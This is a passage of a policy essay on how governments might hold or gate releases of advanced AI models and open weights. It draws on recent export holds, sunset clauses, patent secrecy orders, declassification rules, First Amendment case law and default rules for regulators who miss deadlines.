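Anthropic then trained a new classifier. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards, and Commerce withdrew the license requirement 18 days after imposing it. Officials accepted a fix for one known weakness without requiring proof that every weakness had been fixed. An applicant could meet that standard, but nobody had written it down beforehand. Anthropic admits that the industry has no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. It is drafting one with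 Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

The power that Commerce used was poorly suited to judging AI safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one of that power's two legal grounds concerns foreign military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground included a test for AI safeguards, so the company and the government had to negotiate one while the model was off the market.

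OpenAI's hold was less strict and less clearly defined. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The request grew out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had agreed to a short-term step at the government's request, but that such a process should not become the long-term default. After CAISI ran further tests, OpenAI made the model generally available 13 days after the preview began.

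When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a release, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. On that account there was never a hold, just as the EU had said there was never a moratorium. If OpenAI had waited six months, it would have had no refusal to appeal and no official who admitted to refusing. The Center for AI Safety also cites reports that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations, so other developers may not find out what passed.

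Neither hold became a ban, perhaps because the companies waiting had leverage. Anthropic had already released Fable to its customers, and it described the order as recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Those users knew what they had lost, and one of them sued within weeks. Both companies could also send experts to meet officials. A small developer waiting to publish its first capable model would have far less leverage.

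### Why published weights are the harder case

The fix that ended the Fable hold would not work for a downloadable model. Anthropic's classifier is a separate program that runs on systems the company controls and passes blocked requests to an older model. Someone who downloads weights can leave the classifier out. Both sides could also revisit the decision to let Fable back on the market. If a worse jailbreak had turned up in July, Anthropic could have retrained the classifier, and Commerce could have tried to restore the license requirement.

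An official who approves the release of weights can't undo it, and has to judge how the model will behave once other people have removed its safeguards. This makes published weights more like Mythos than Fable. At the end of June, after the controls on both models had been lifted, Mythos was still available only to a limited set of US organizations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for other partners. Eighteen days is therefore a poor estimate of how long the same officials would take to decide on an open model of similar ability.

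The release of OpenAI's gpt-oss models shows that an evidence gate for weights can open, at least when a company runs it. OpenAI had planned to publish the weights in early summer 2025 but postponed the release in June. On July 11, Altman announced a second delay for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and said OpenAI didn't know how long this would take. OpenAI published the weights 25 days later, on August 5, together with its worst-case fine-tuning study.

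The delay had no set end date, so it was an evidence gate rather than a fixed delay. OpenAI gave reasons for it and used a standard that its model could pass even with the safeguards removed, so a gate for weights need not be a ban. But OpenAI wanted its own model to pass, and a company that gains from a release is likely to approve it too readily. A regulator that takes the blame for a release is likely to refuse too often. The 25-day delay is therefore weak evidence of how a regulator would have acted on the same test results.

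### When an indefinite hold is the right result

Supporters of a strict gate can accept much of this without being troubled. If a model would let a novice start a pandemic, they want it held indefinitely, and they think a law that releases it on a set date has failed. The Centre for Future Generations wrote this into its proposal.

They can also argue that drifting into a ban is the cheaper mistake. In the worked comparison, where one model in ten was dangerous, refusing everything was only slightly worse than a six-month delay. The ranking depends heavily on how common dangerous models are:

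| Share of models that are dangerous | Publish now | Publish after six months | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 10% | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | −42 | −19 | 0 |

An accidental ban gives up nearly all the benefit of open weights to avoid a small risk in the top row, but it is the best of the three choices in the bottom row. People who expect each generation of models to be more dangerous than the last think the world is moving toward the bottom row, and this year's rapid growth in cyber capability gives their view some support. But a badly designed gate would also cover many weaker models, and we can infer little about those from the share for the strongest ones.

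This is a good argument for refusing dangerous models, but not for leaving applications unanswered. A regulator who finds a model too dangerous can say so, publish as much of the reasoning as security allows and let the developer contest the decision. A legislature that believes models above a certain level of ability should never be downloadable can write that into law and defend it to voters. The EU's ministers never had to win a vote to ban GM crops, because blocking approvals was enough.

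A refusal that was justified at first can also stay in force after the reasons for it are gone. If a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model, or defenders finish stockpiling vaccines, the refusal may no longer protect anyone. A sunset clause can force a review on a set date. The regulator could allow an earlier review by listing in the refusal the changes that would reopen the case, so that the developer could reapply as soon as one occurred.

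## Sunset clauses: what expires, and who can renew it

A sunset clause ends something on a set date unless somebody renews it. In a law on model weights, it could end the hold on one model, the regulator's power to impose holds, or the capability threshold that determines which models need approval. These have different effects, and a legislator who promises "a sunset" could mean any of them.

### Three things that can expire

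Suppose a law requires approval for any model that scores 50 or more on a test of dangerous abilities. A developer applies to publish the weights of a model called Heron, which scores 55, and the regulator refuses. One part of the law expires on June 1, 2029. By then, a rival has built a model exactly as capable as Heron, and Heron's developer has finished a successor that scores 70.

| What ends on June 1, 2029 | Heron (55) | Rival's equal model (55) | Heron's successor (70) |
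|---|---|---|---|
| The hold on Heron | Free to publish | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| The power to impose new holds | Still on hold | Free to publish | Free to publish |
| The threshold of 50, which rises to 60 | Free to publish | Free to publish | Needs approval |

The middle row assumes that existing holds survive when the regulator's power ends. Heron then cannot be released, although its more dangerous successor can, and there may be no regulator left to lift the hold. If the law ends existing holds along with the power, all three models can be released on the same day.

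Unless something replaces an expired threshold, either no model needs approval or every model does, depending on the law's wording. Thresholds can also become too strict or too loose before they expire. A test score limit of 50 may have made sense when the best open models scored 45, but it protects nobody once foreign developers have published models that score 60. A limit on computing power can also become too loose, because developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing, and dangerous models start to fall below it.

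### Renewal terms

A one-year hold that an official can renew with a signature may outlast a five-year hold that only the legislature can renew. The date therefore matters less than the terms of renewal:

- who has to act (the regulator, a separate panel, the legislature or, for some emergency blocks, a court)
- what they have to find
- how long each renewal lasts
- whether later renewals are harder to get

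Small differences in how often a regulator renews holds compound quickly. If it renews 90% of six-month holds each time they come up for renewal, about 66% are still in force after two years. If it renews half, about 6% are.

Two older American systems show how much the terms matter. Both deal with information that the government can't recall once it is public.

### Patent secrecy orders

A patent application has to explain an invention well enough for others to make it. If a defense agency thinks that publishing the explanation would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent rights and face a fine or prison.

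35 U.S.C. 181, *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, limits a secrecy order to one year. But the Commissioner of Patents "shall renew" it for another year whenever the agency that asked for it determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. The agency therefore decides whether its own order continues, and the Patent Office can't refuse. There is no limit on the number of renewals, and the standard is the same each time. Orders in force during a war or a declared national emergency continue without renewal until some months after the war or emergency ends.

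Aftergood, in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, gives the Patent Office's figures:

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders rescinded | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

Counting each order once a year, agencies had about 24,100 chances to end an order in those four years, and they ended 73. About 99.7% of orders therefore survived each year. At that rate, it would take roughly 230 years for half of them to end. The number of orders has kept growing, and Hansen (2026), a patent attorney, puts it at 6,543 in the video *Your patent sucks*.

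Some secrecy orders have lasted for decades. Gerald Ross applied for a patent on a device to defeat radar jamming in October 1977 and received it in June 2014 (Aftergood, 2014). According to FA Magazine's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret*, the oldest orders date from the early 1940s, and one researcher thinks they almost certainly concern nuclear technology.

The system is less harsh than these figures make it look. Nestor (2026) points out in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the great majority of orders apply to inventions by the government or its contractors, who may have no wish to publish. Private inventors received about 15 new orders a year. The Federation of American Scientists (2015) looked at patents that were released after more than 20 years and saw no obvious abuse. Many of the renewals may be justified, because a weapon design can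 stay dangerous for decades.

But outsiders can't tell whether an agency reconsiders an order each year or renews it without review. An inventor can ask for the order to be removed and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor thinks this is unlikely to succeed, because the inventor may not know what the objection is. The statute also lets inventors claim compensation from the agency, which could discourage officials from renewing orders, but Nestor cites a 1980 congressional report that called this right "more illusory than real".

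The power to issue secrecy orders on inventions was once temporary. The government used the orders in both world wars and lifted most of the wartime ones in November 1945. By 1951, the coming peace treaty with Japan was about to force disclosure of the inventions that were still secret. The approaching expiry forced Congress to make a decision, as supporters of sunset clauses would hope, but Congress made the power permanent by passing a law that extended the orders into peacetime.

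### Automatic declassification after 25 years

The US government's own secrets are subject to stricter renewal terms. Under Executive Order 13526, classified records of permanent historical value lose their protection at the end of the year in which they turn 25, "whether or not the records have been reviewed".

An agency can ask for an exemption at least a year in advance. It has to describe the information, explain why it must stay secret and propose a date or event for its release. It also has to show that release "should clearly and demonstrably be expected to" cause one of nine listed kinds of harm, such as exposing a human source or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. A panel of officials from several agencies then decides. According to the National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification*, an exemption takes effect only if the panel approves it; otherwise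 the records are declassified on schedule.

| | Patent secrecy orders | Automatic declassification |
|---|---|---|
| First period | 1 year | 25 years |
| Who can extend it | The agency that wanted secrecy | A panel, at the agency's request |
| Required finding | The national interest still requires secrecy | Release would clearly cause a listed harm |
| Later deadlines | Every year | At 50 and 75 years |
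| Do extensions get harder? | No | Yes |

At 50 years, the general exemptions cover only human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, and an agency can seek others only in extraordinary cases. At 75, the panel must formally approve any further secrecy. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-04* (2026) lists 32 agencies and military commands with exemptions at 25 years. Of these, 28 have special exemptions at 50 years and seven at 75. The number drops at 75 partly because some of these bodies are too young to have records that old. The notice's list does not include how many pages each exemption covers.

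Declassification is much less automatic than the order suggests. David's *Can We Finally See Those Records?* describes how presidents after Bill Clinton, who created the program in 1995, pushed back its deadlines and added grounds for exemption. Agencies also prefer to read files before releasing them. In fiscal year 2016 they reviewed 102.2 million pages and declassified 43.9 million, or 43%, according to infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017). That total includes some other kinds of review.

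This still compares well with patent secrecy, where about 93% of orders would remain in force after 25 years at the recent rate of renewal. Agencies kept secret 57% of the pages they reviewed in 2016. The comparison is rough because the two systems protect different things, but it suggests that an outside panel and a demanding standard make some difference.

The reviews take a lot of staff. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) reports the equivalent of 390 full-time employees working on automatic declassification alone. The panel also hears appeals from people who requested particular documents. It has a backlog of more than 1,200 appeals, over half of them because an agency missed its own deadline, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification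 Decisions* (2026).

The government can take decades to release even famous records. On September 11, 2026, it released papers of the commission that investigated the 2001 attacks, including a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence reports that presidents had received beforehand. The commission had wanted the papers released, and the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) recounts that an advisory body had asked for their release for nearly two decades.

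### A bill with a seven-year sunset

US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing program for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers could not deploy such a system unless they took part and handed over whatever the department requested, which could include the weights. The bill expressly counts an open-source release as deployment. A violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

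The bill requires developers to have their models tested but sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could publish a model's weights even after alarming results.

Only one of its three main parts would expire:

| Part of the bill | When it would end |
|---|---|
| The testing program | Seven years after enactment, unless Congress renews it |
| The ban on deploying without taking part | No date |
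| The threshold of 10^26 calculations | No date; the Energy Secretary can propose a new definition, but Congress has to approve it |

If the program has ended by year eight, nobody could take part in it, but deploying without taking part would still be illegal. A court would probably treat the ban as having ended with the program, but a developer facing fines of $1 million a day might not want to be the first to test that. One extra sentence in the bill would settle the question.

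A threshold that made sense at the start could also be badly out of date long before the seven-year program ended, and replacing it would take an act of Congress. Seven years before the senators introduced their bill, OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-2. The bill would require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year, but Congress would not have to act on the plan.

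The bill sets no terms for renewal, such as a required finding or a maximum length. Such terms would bind Congress only weakly, since a later Congress could change them. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) predicts that the program would be "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort". The history of patent secrecy lends some support to that prediction, as does the bill's request that the department recommend licensing requirements.

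As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Should each renewal be harder than the last?

A model doesn't become safer just because time has passed, and this counts against a rising burden of proof. In its favor, a rising burden seems fair to developers, because a regulator that has had two years to study a model should have better evidence than it had at first.

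In the earlier worked comparison, the limit for approval after six months was a 12% chance of danger (6 units of benefit divided by 50 of harm). Suppose that a year later the benefit has fallen to 3. The right limit now depends on what defenders have done in the meantime:

- If they have fixed most of the software flaws that the model could exploit, the harm may be down to 10. The regulator should approve if the chance of danger is below 3/10, or 30%.
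- If the danger is a pathogen and there is still no vaccine, the harm may still be 50. The regulator should approve only if the chance is below 3/50, or 6%.

If the law required the regulator to show a higher chance of danger at every renewal, it would get the first case right but release the second model too early. It would be better to make the process more demanding each time and keep the standard of danger the same. For the first renewal, the regulator might have to repeat its tests and compare the model with the best open models then available. For the second, a separate panel could decide, as one does for old government secrets. Its members would not be defending their own earlier decision, so they would have less reason to renew out of habit.

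The comparison with other open models would be enough to end many holds. If open-weight models stay about as far behind the leading closed models as they are now, a foreign developer will often have published an equally capable model by the first or second six-month renewal, and the regulator should then have to lift the hold.

### Lapses that nobody can reverse

Supporters of sunset clauses want to make officials review old decisions, including refusals whose reasons no longer apply. Legislators may also give a regulator a new power for three years when they would never grant it permanently.

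Patent secrecy shows that a sunset clause can fail when renewal becomes routine. A hold can also lapse because nobody is at work to renew it. A dispute over the federal budget shut down the US government from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) notes that the board had to postpone its public meeting on the 9/11 records. If a hold on a dangerous model had come up for renewal in those six weeks, it could have lapsed, leaving the developer free to publish the weights.

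Lobbying is a further problem. Opponents of a permanent law need a repeal that passes both houses of Congress and usually gets the president's signature, while opponents of an expiring law only have to block its renewal in one house. They also know years ahead when to spend their money. Agencies that want to keep their powers can prepare for the same date.

Lapses do more damage with published weights than with most things that governments regulate. Suppose the regulator's power expires because Congress is deadlocked, and Congress restores it three weeks later. A company that launched a closed model during the lapse would have to comply with the restored law or withdraw the model, but any weights published in those three weeks would stay public. On the figures in the worked comparison, one dangerous model released during the lapse would cancel out the benefit of about seven safe releases.

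Old government records can't be recalled once released either, but officials usually have a second chance to catch a mistake because the government still holds the papers in its own archive. The executive order lets an agency delay declassification for up to three years after it discovers records it had overlooked. Even after declassification, some files may need another review before the public sees them, according to the National Archives' *NDC Release Lists* (2026). But a model's developer already has the weights and may want to post them as soon as the hold ends.

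A law can guard against accidental lapses and still keep the expiry date. If the regulator's power ends, existing holds could continue for another 90 days, which would give Congress time to correct an oversight without leaving any model on hold indefinitely. When a hold on a single model expires, the law could require the developer to give 30 days' notice before publishing, so that a regulator that had forgotten the date could still decide whether to renew. Thresholds should stay in force until the legislature replaces them, but the law should set a fixed date for reviewing them. An outdated threshold may make some developers apply for approval needlessly or miss some dangerous models, but without any threshold, the law might cover no models at all.

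## What courts require of a hold on publication

A hold can also end because a court strikes down the law behind it. In the United States, the most likely ground is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. If publishing weights counts as speech, a hold is a prior restraint, meaning a government bar on speech before it is published. Courts presume that prior restraints are invalid, but they allow some licensing systems with safeguards against abuse.

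### The film censors of Maryland

The safeguards come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Freedman showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theater without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that the censors would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway. The Court reversed the conviction. It allowed states to require that exhibitors submit films in advance, on four conditions:

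- The censor must either license the film or go to court within a short period that the law specifies.
- Any bar before the court rules must last only for the shortest fixed period that a sound decision allows.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.
- The government must prove that the law doesn't protect the film.

Maryland's film censorship law set no time limit for the censors. In the only reported case that gave the length of an appeal, the first ruling took four months and the final one six. The state's highest court had overruled the censors in every reported case, and the U.S. Supreme Court thought censors were inherently biased toward banning films, "because the censor's business is to censor". The justices also worried that an exhibitor might win only after the best time to show the film had passed. A developer whose model loses half its value every six months could object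 to a delay for the same reason.

The Court let Freedman challenge the whole licensing system even though he had never applied for a license. If the same rule covered model weights, a developer could challenge a regulator-approval requirement as soon as it took effect, without waiting to be refused.

In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Chicago film ordinance that gave officials 50 to 57 days before they had to go to court. But the justices had said in *Freedman* that time limits could vary with the business, and testers need longer to fine-tune and attack a model than a censor needs to watch a film. A court might therefore accept a hold of 60 or 90 days on weights, especially if developers could submit a model while they were still selling access to it.

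### A deadline that doesn't bind

In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), six U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that a city licensing system was invalid even though it included a deadline. Dallas's 1986 ordinance required adult bookstores, theaters and similar businesses to get a license, and told the chief of police to approve one within 30 days. But the city could not issue a license until the health department, the fire department and the building official had approved the premises, and they had no deadline. The Court found that this let the city postpone a license indefinitely.

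A law on weights could easily repeat this mistake. For example, it might give the regulator 60 days to decide but start the count only when government testers finish. If the testers have no deadline, the regulator can take indefinitely long to decide. A rule that starts the count when the application is "complete" has the same weakness if the regulator decides what "complete" means.

The six justices disagreed about who should have to go to court. Justice O'Connor, writing for three of them, thought Dallas didn't have to, because city officials checked an applicant's general qualifications and did not judge what it would sell. She also thought an applicant whose whole business depended on a license had a strong reason to sue, while an exhibitor might give up on a single film. The other three would have required the city to go to court.

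An evidence gate for weights is closer to the film case on the first point, because the regulator judges the particular model and uses a good deal of discretion. The second point depends on the applicant, since a large company with a flagship model would sue but a university group with one modest model probably wouldn't.

The U.S. Supreme Court has since relaxed the requirements for some permits. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it held that a permit system for events in public parks didn't need the *Freedman* safeguards because it was content-neutral, meaning officials granted or refused permits without regard to what people planned to say. In *Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), it considered an adult-business ordinance whose time limits typically came to about 40 days. The dispute was about the speed of court review, and the justices decided that Colorado's ordinary court procedures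 were good enough, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *FW/PBS, Inc. v. City of Dallas (1990)*.

### Are weights speech?

These requirements apply to weights only if the First Amendment covers them, and lawyers disagree about whether it does. The argument usually starts with the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley in the 1990s who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission to share it, and the department refused permission for both the source code and the paper describing it.

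Bernstein sued and won. The appeals court held in 1999 that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It expressly declined to say the same of object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the dispute ended before that panel ruled. The opinion is therefore not binding, though other courts have borrowed its reasoning.

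In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights belong with object code. A programmer can read a few lines of Python and see what they do, but even an expert learns nothing from reading billions of numbers. People share weights so that machines can run them. To the objection that people can learn from weights, Rozenshtein responds with law professor Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which isn't speech even though handing it to someone may be the best way to explain it.

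He concedes some exceptions. Someone might post weights as a protest against AI regulation, and a ban that stopped people from using models at all might violate their rights, just as a ban on a video game would. But he points out that most users reach models through the cloud and never need the weights. In a Lawfare article, Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield add that limits on sharing weights target what the weights do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits, even on source code.

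Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes nearly the opposite view. The paper argues that a language model's weights are data that encode a huge collection of human speech, which people selected and weighted. The Supreme Court protects editors who compile other people's words, even when they use algorithms. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts, which suggests to Paradis that weights carry a point of view. He doesn't think it matters that people can't read the weights, since they can't read the etchings on a CD-ROM either.

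If Paradis is right, courts should apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces only intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a substantial connection between that interest and the rule.

One weakness of the CD comparison is that a disc plays back what somebody recorded, whereas a model can produce text that neither its developer nor its user had thought of. Salib (2024) relies on this difference to argue that even a model's outputs are not protected speech, though he accepts that rules on tools people use to speak deserve some scrutiny. Paradis's point about editorial choice is stronger. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, extends it to the choice of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails, and adds that Americans have a right to receive information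 whatever its source. On that theory, an American who wanted to download a Chinese model might be able to challenge a hold even if the model's developer had no First Amendment rights.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model but not the weights. Paradis would give the algorithms less protection than the weights, so the two papers disagree about which part of a model is the speech. Mark and Scher still advise legislators to assume strong protection and to include safeguards much like *Freedman*'s: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden on the government to justify refusals. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors strict limits on AI, so the advice comes from people who want such laws to survive.

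Whether model weights are speech was still an open question in October 2026, when Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argued that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections either way. This is a sensible precaution, because a deadline and a route to court would improve an approval requirement anyway. Leaving them out risks a ruling that suspends the whole law, which could do as much damage as an accidental lapse.

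### A gate without a deadline

If the *Freedman* safeguards do apply, an American evidence gate with no deadline is very likely invalid, because courts struck down the laws in Maryland and Dallas for giving officials unlimited time. A strict gate like the one the Centre for Future Generations proposed would have a second problem, because it requires the developer to show that the model is safe. Anthropic's option of making the agency sue for any remedy fits the safeguards much better.

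The safeguards would still allow the government to block the release of dangerous models. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, after the government persuaded the judge that publication could do irreparable harm. The order lasted about six months, until a newspaper published a letter containing similar information and the government dropped the case.

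The Supreme Court has also accepted national security as a compelling interest without proof of an imminent attack. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups even peaceful skills such as conflict resolution. Mark and Scher think the government could use this case to defend limits on models that help people make biological weapons, but they expect some judges to find the risk of losing control of AI too speculative.

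The clear standards that courts demand are hard to keep current because dangerous abilities change faster than agencies write rules. By Mark and Scher's count, a significant federal rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment and another 90 days in a final review. Those steps add up to seven to eight months, not including the time to write the rule. Until the rule was updated, a regulator would have to either test new models only for old dangers or add unpublished tests and give developers grounds to sue. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this procedure.

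Congress would have to authorize either a fixed delay or a requirement for regulator approval. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts have required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the authority to restrict open releases generally.

### Would a fixed delay do better?

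Under a fixed delay, no official acts as a censor by reviewing the model's outputs or stalling an application, and everyone knows when publication will be allowed. The government would call the delay a content-neutral rule about the time and manner of publication, and could add that developers remain free to sell access and publish their research in the meantime.

The developer would reply that the delay silences every developer without a finding against any of them. In *Teitel* the Court would not let officials take 57 days before going to court, so it might seem odd to let a legislature impose 90 days with no court involved. The best answer is that the Court was worried about officials who might suppress a film they disliked, and a rule that treats all models alike doesn't create that risk. But this answer works only if a court accepts that the rule is content-neutral. If the court instead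 applied strict scrutiny, the delay would be poorly tailored because it holds back harmless models along with dangerous ones.

The table gives the likely result under the First Amendment for each way a court might view model weights. A "gate with safeguards" is a requirement for regulator approval with a firm deadline, prompt court review and the burden of proof on the regulator.

| View of the law | Gate with no deadline | Gate with safeguards | 90-day delay |
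|---|---|---|---|
| Weights are not speech | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Weights are speech, but the law is content-neutral | Doubtful | Probably valid | Probably valid |
| Weights are speech, and the law targets content | Invalid | Best chance | Probably invalid |

The open-ended gate is doubtful even in the middle row, because *Thomas* still requires adequate standards and effective court review.

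A legislature could make a fixed delay easier to defend in court by narrowing it. A court judging how well the delay fits its purpose would notice if the delay held back models like Amazon's Ergo, which trailed an open model already available. Exempting such models would help, as would applying the delay only to models above a threshold. The threshold would preferably be based on computing power, because a court might see the delay as a rule about content if the threshold were a score on questions about pathogens.

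### Suing a regulator that stays silent

If weights are not speech, a developer who gets no answer has to rely on ordinary administrative law. The US Administrative Procedure Act lets courts "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but the developer must point to a specific decision the agency is legally required to make. On the White House's account of the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI needed no permission, so there was no decision for a court to compel. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from this part of the act, so a company waiting for an export license could not use it.

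Courts judge delay by six factors from *TRAC v. FCC* (1984). A consumer group had asked a federal appeals court to make the Federal Communications Commission decide whether the telephone company AT&T owed its customers refunds, a question the agency had left open for years. The court set out these considerations:

- The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
- A timetable set by Congress can show what is reasonable.
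- Delay is less tolerable when human health and welfare are at stake than in purely economic matters.
- Speeding up one decision may hold up more important work.
- The court should weigh the interests that the delay harms.
- A delay can be unreasonable even if the agency has done nothing improper.

The factors would give a developer limited help. A regulator would argue that caution protects human health, and that reviewing one model sooner would delay others. A court can accept the second argument even when the agency has missed a statutory deadline. The same court found in *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991) that the Food and Drug Administration had broken its 180-day deadline for generic drugs, but refused to order faster action because that would only have moved Barr ahead of other applicants.

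Courts do sometimes order a slow agency to act. In 2004 the same court ordered federal energy regulators to answer a petition that had waited more than six years, and said that a reasonable time is usually weeks or months, not years. But six years is about 18 times as long as an open-weight lag of four months.

Even a quick suit would be slow by that measure. The federal government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint. Suppose a developer sues after waiting six months for the regulator to decide, the court takes four months, as in the Maryland film case, and the regulator gets two more months to decide. By then a year has passed, and a model whose value halves every six months would have a quarter of its value left. If other developers are four months behind, one of them would have published an equal model about eight months earlier. The court would also have ordered the regulator only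 to decide, so the regulator could still refuse.

Courts can move much faster when they treat a case as urgent. In 1971 the government sued to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled against the government 15 days later. Whether weights count as speech could therefore determine both how quickly a developer gets a hearing and which side has to prove its case.

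The European Union's equivalent is the action for failure to act. A company first formally calls on an EU institution to make a decision. If the institution has not taken a position within two months, the company has another two months to sue. If the institution refuses, the company has to challenge the refusal in a separate case. The procedure covers only EU bodies, so a developer held up by a national regulator would have to use that country's courts.

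Pioneer Hi-Bred, the seed company behind 1507 corn, applied in 2001 for permission to have the corn grown. It sued the European Commission in 2010, and in September 2013 the court declared that the Commission had failed to act. The judges had no power to approve the corn, so after 12 years Pioneer had won only the right to have its application move forward.

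## What the law does when the regulator misses its deadline

A court can order a slow regulator to decide, but the order usually comes too late to help an AI developer. A legislature can avoid most such lawsuits by including a default on silence, a rule for what happens if the deadline passes without a decision.

A review with a deadline falls between a fixed delay and a requirement for regulator approval, and the law's treatment of a missed deadline determines which one it resembles. Suppose the regulator has 90 days and never responds to any developer. If silence counts as permission, every developer may publish its model weights on day 90, as under a fixed delay. If it counts as refusal, no developer may ever publish.

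### Four defaults

- **Deemed approval:** the developer may publish the weights.
- **Deemed refusal:** the developer may not publish, but can appeal as if the regulator had refused.
- **Single extension:** the regulator gets one more period of fixed length, provided it states its reasons.
- **Lapsing block:** the developer may publish unless the regulator has imposed an emergency block, which ends after a set period unless a court upholds it.

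A single extension only postpones the choice, because the law still needs a rule for the end of the extra time.

The choice between deemed approval and deemed refusal affects only the models that the regulator hasn't finished reviewing. In the earlier worked comparison, where one model in ten was dangerous, publishing everything after six months was worth 1 and refusing everything was worth 0, so deemed approval would be slightly better if the unfinished cases were typical. But a regulator tends to clear the easy cases first, so the unfinished models are probably more likely than average to be dangerous. If three in ten of them are dangerous, publishing them is worth 6 − 0.3 × 50 = −9 on average, and deemed refusal is much better. As before, the two options are equal when 12% of the models are dangerous.

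The default also affects how officials behave. An official who fears blame can block a model by doing nothing under deemed refusal, but has to issue a refusal and defend it under deemed approval. Deemed approval also lets an official who thinks a model is probably safe avoid signing an approval. The official may simply let the deadline pass, and then outsiders never learn what the tests found.

### OpenAI's blueprint and a reply

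OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint published on June 2 for a federal law, contains the clearest proposal for letting a release go ahead if the regulator does not respond. As mentioned earlier, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block them. The evaluation requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and its response.

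Congress would set the deadline. If CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. This rule is weaker than ordinary deemed approval because the developer could release the model even after a timely, damning report, so a missed deadline would deprive the public only of the report.

Another part of the blueprint would give some developers a reason to help CAISI finish. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems on government devices until those systems had passed through a recognized safety evaluation. A company that sells to the government would therefore want the evaluation even after the deadline had passed, though a developer that gives its weights away and has no federal customers would have much less reason to want it.

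Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a markup of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that the rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest". A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. At that level, Khan thinks CAISI would have more trouble hiring experts, whom the industry can pay better, and setting up computers cleared for classified work than getting enough computing power, since testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. Khan suggests that Congress either fund CAISI to match the number of evaluations or replace automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

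Khan accepts that OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep a single government censor from deciding whether a company can release a model. Khan also thinks disclosure and liability would work tolerably well for most risks, but not for catastrophes, because neither would stop the release and a lawsuit afterwards can't undo the harm.

The objection is stronger for published weights, because a late report is then useful only for warning defenders. Khan adds that the blueprint's duty to report safety incidents doesn't suit open models, because the developer can't see what happens on other people's machines.

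### Refusal by silence and blocks that lapse

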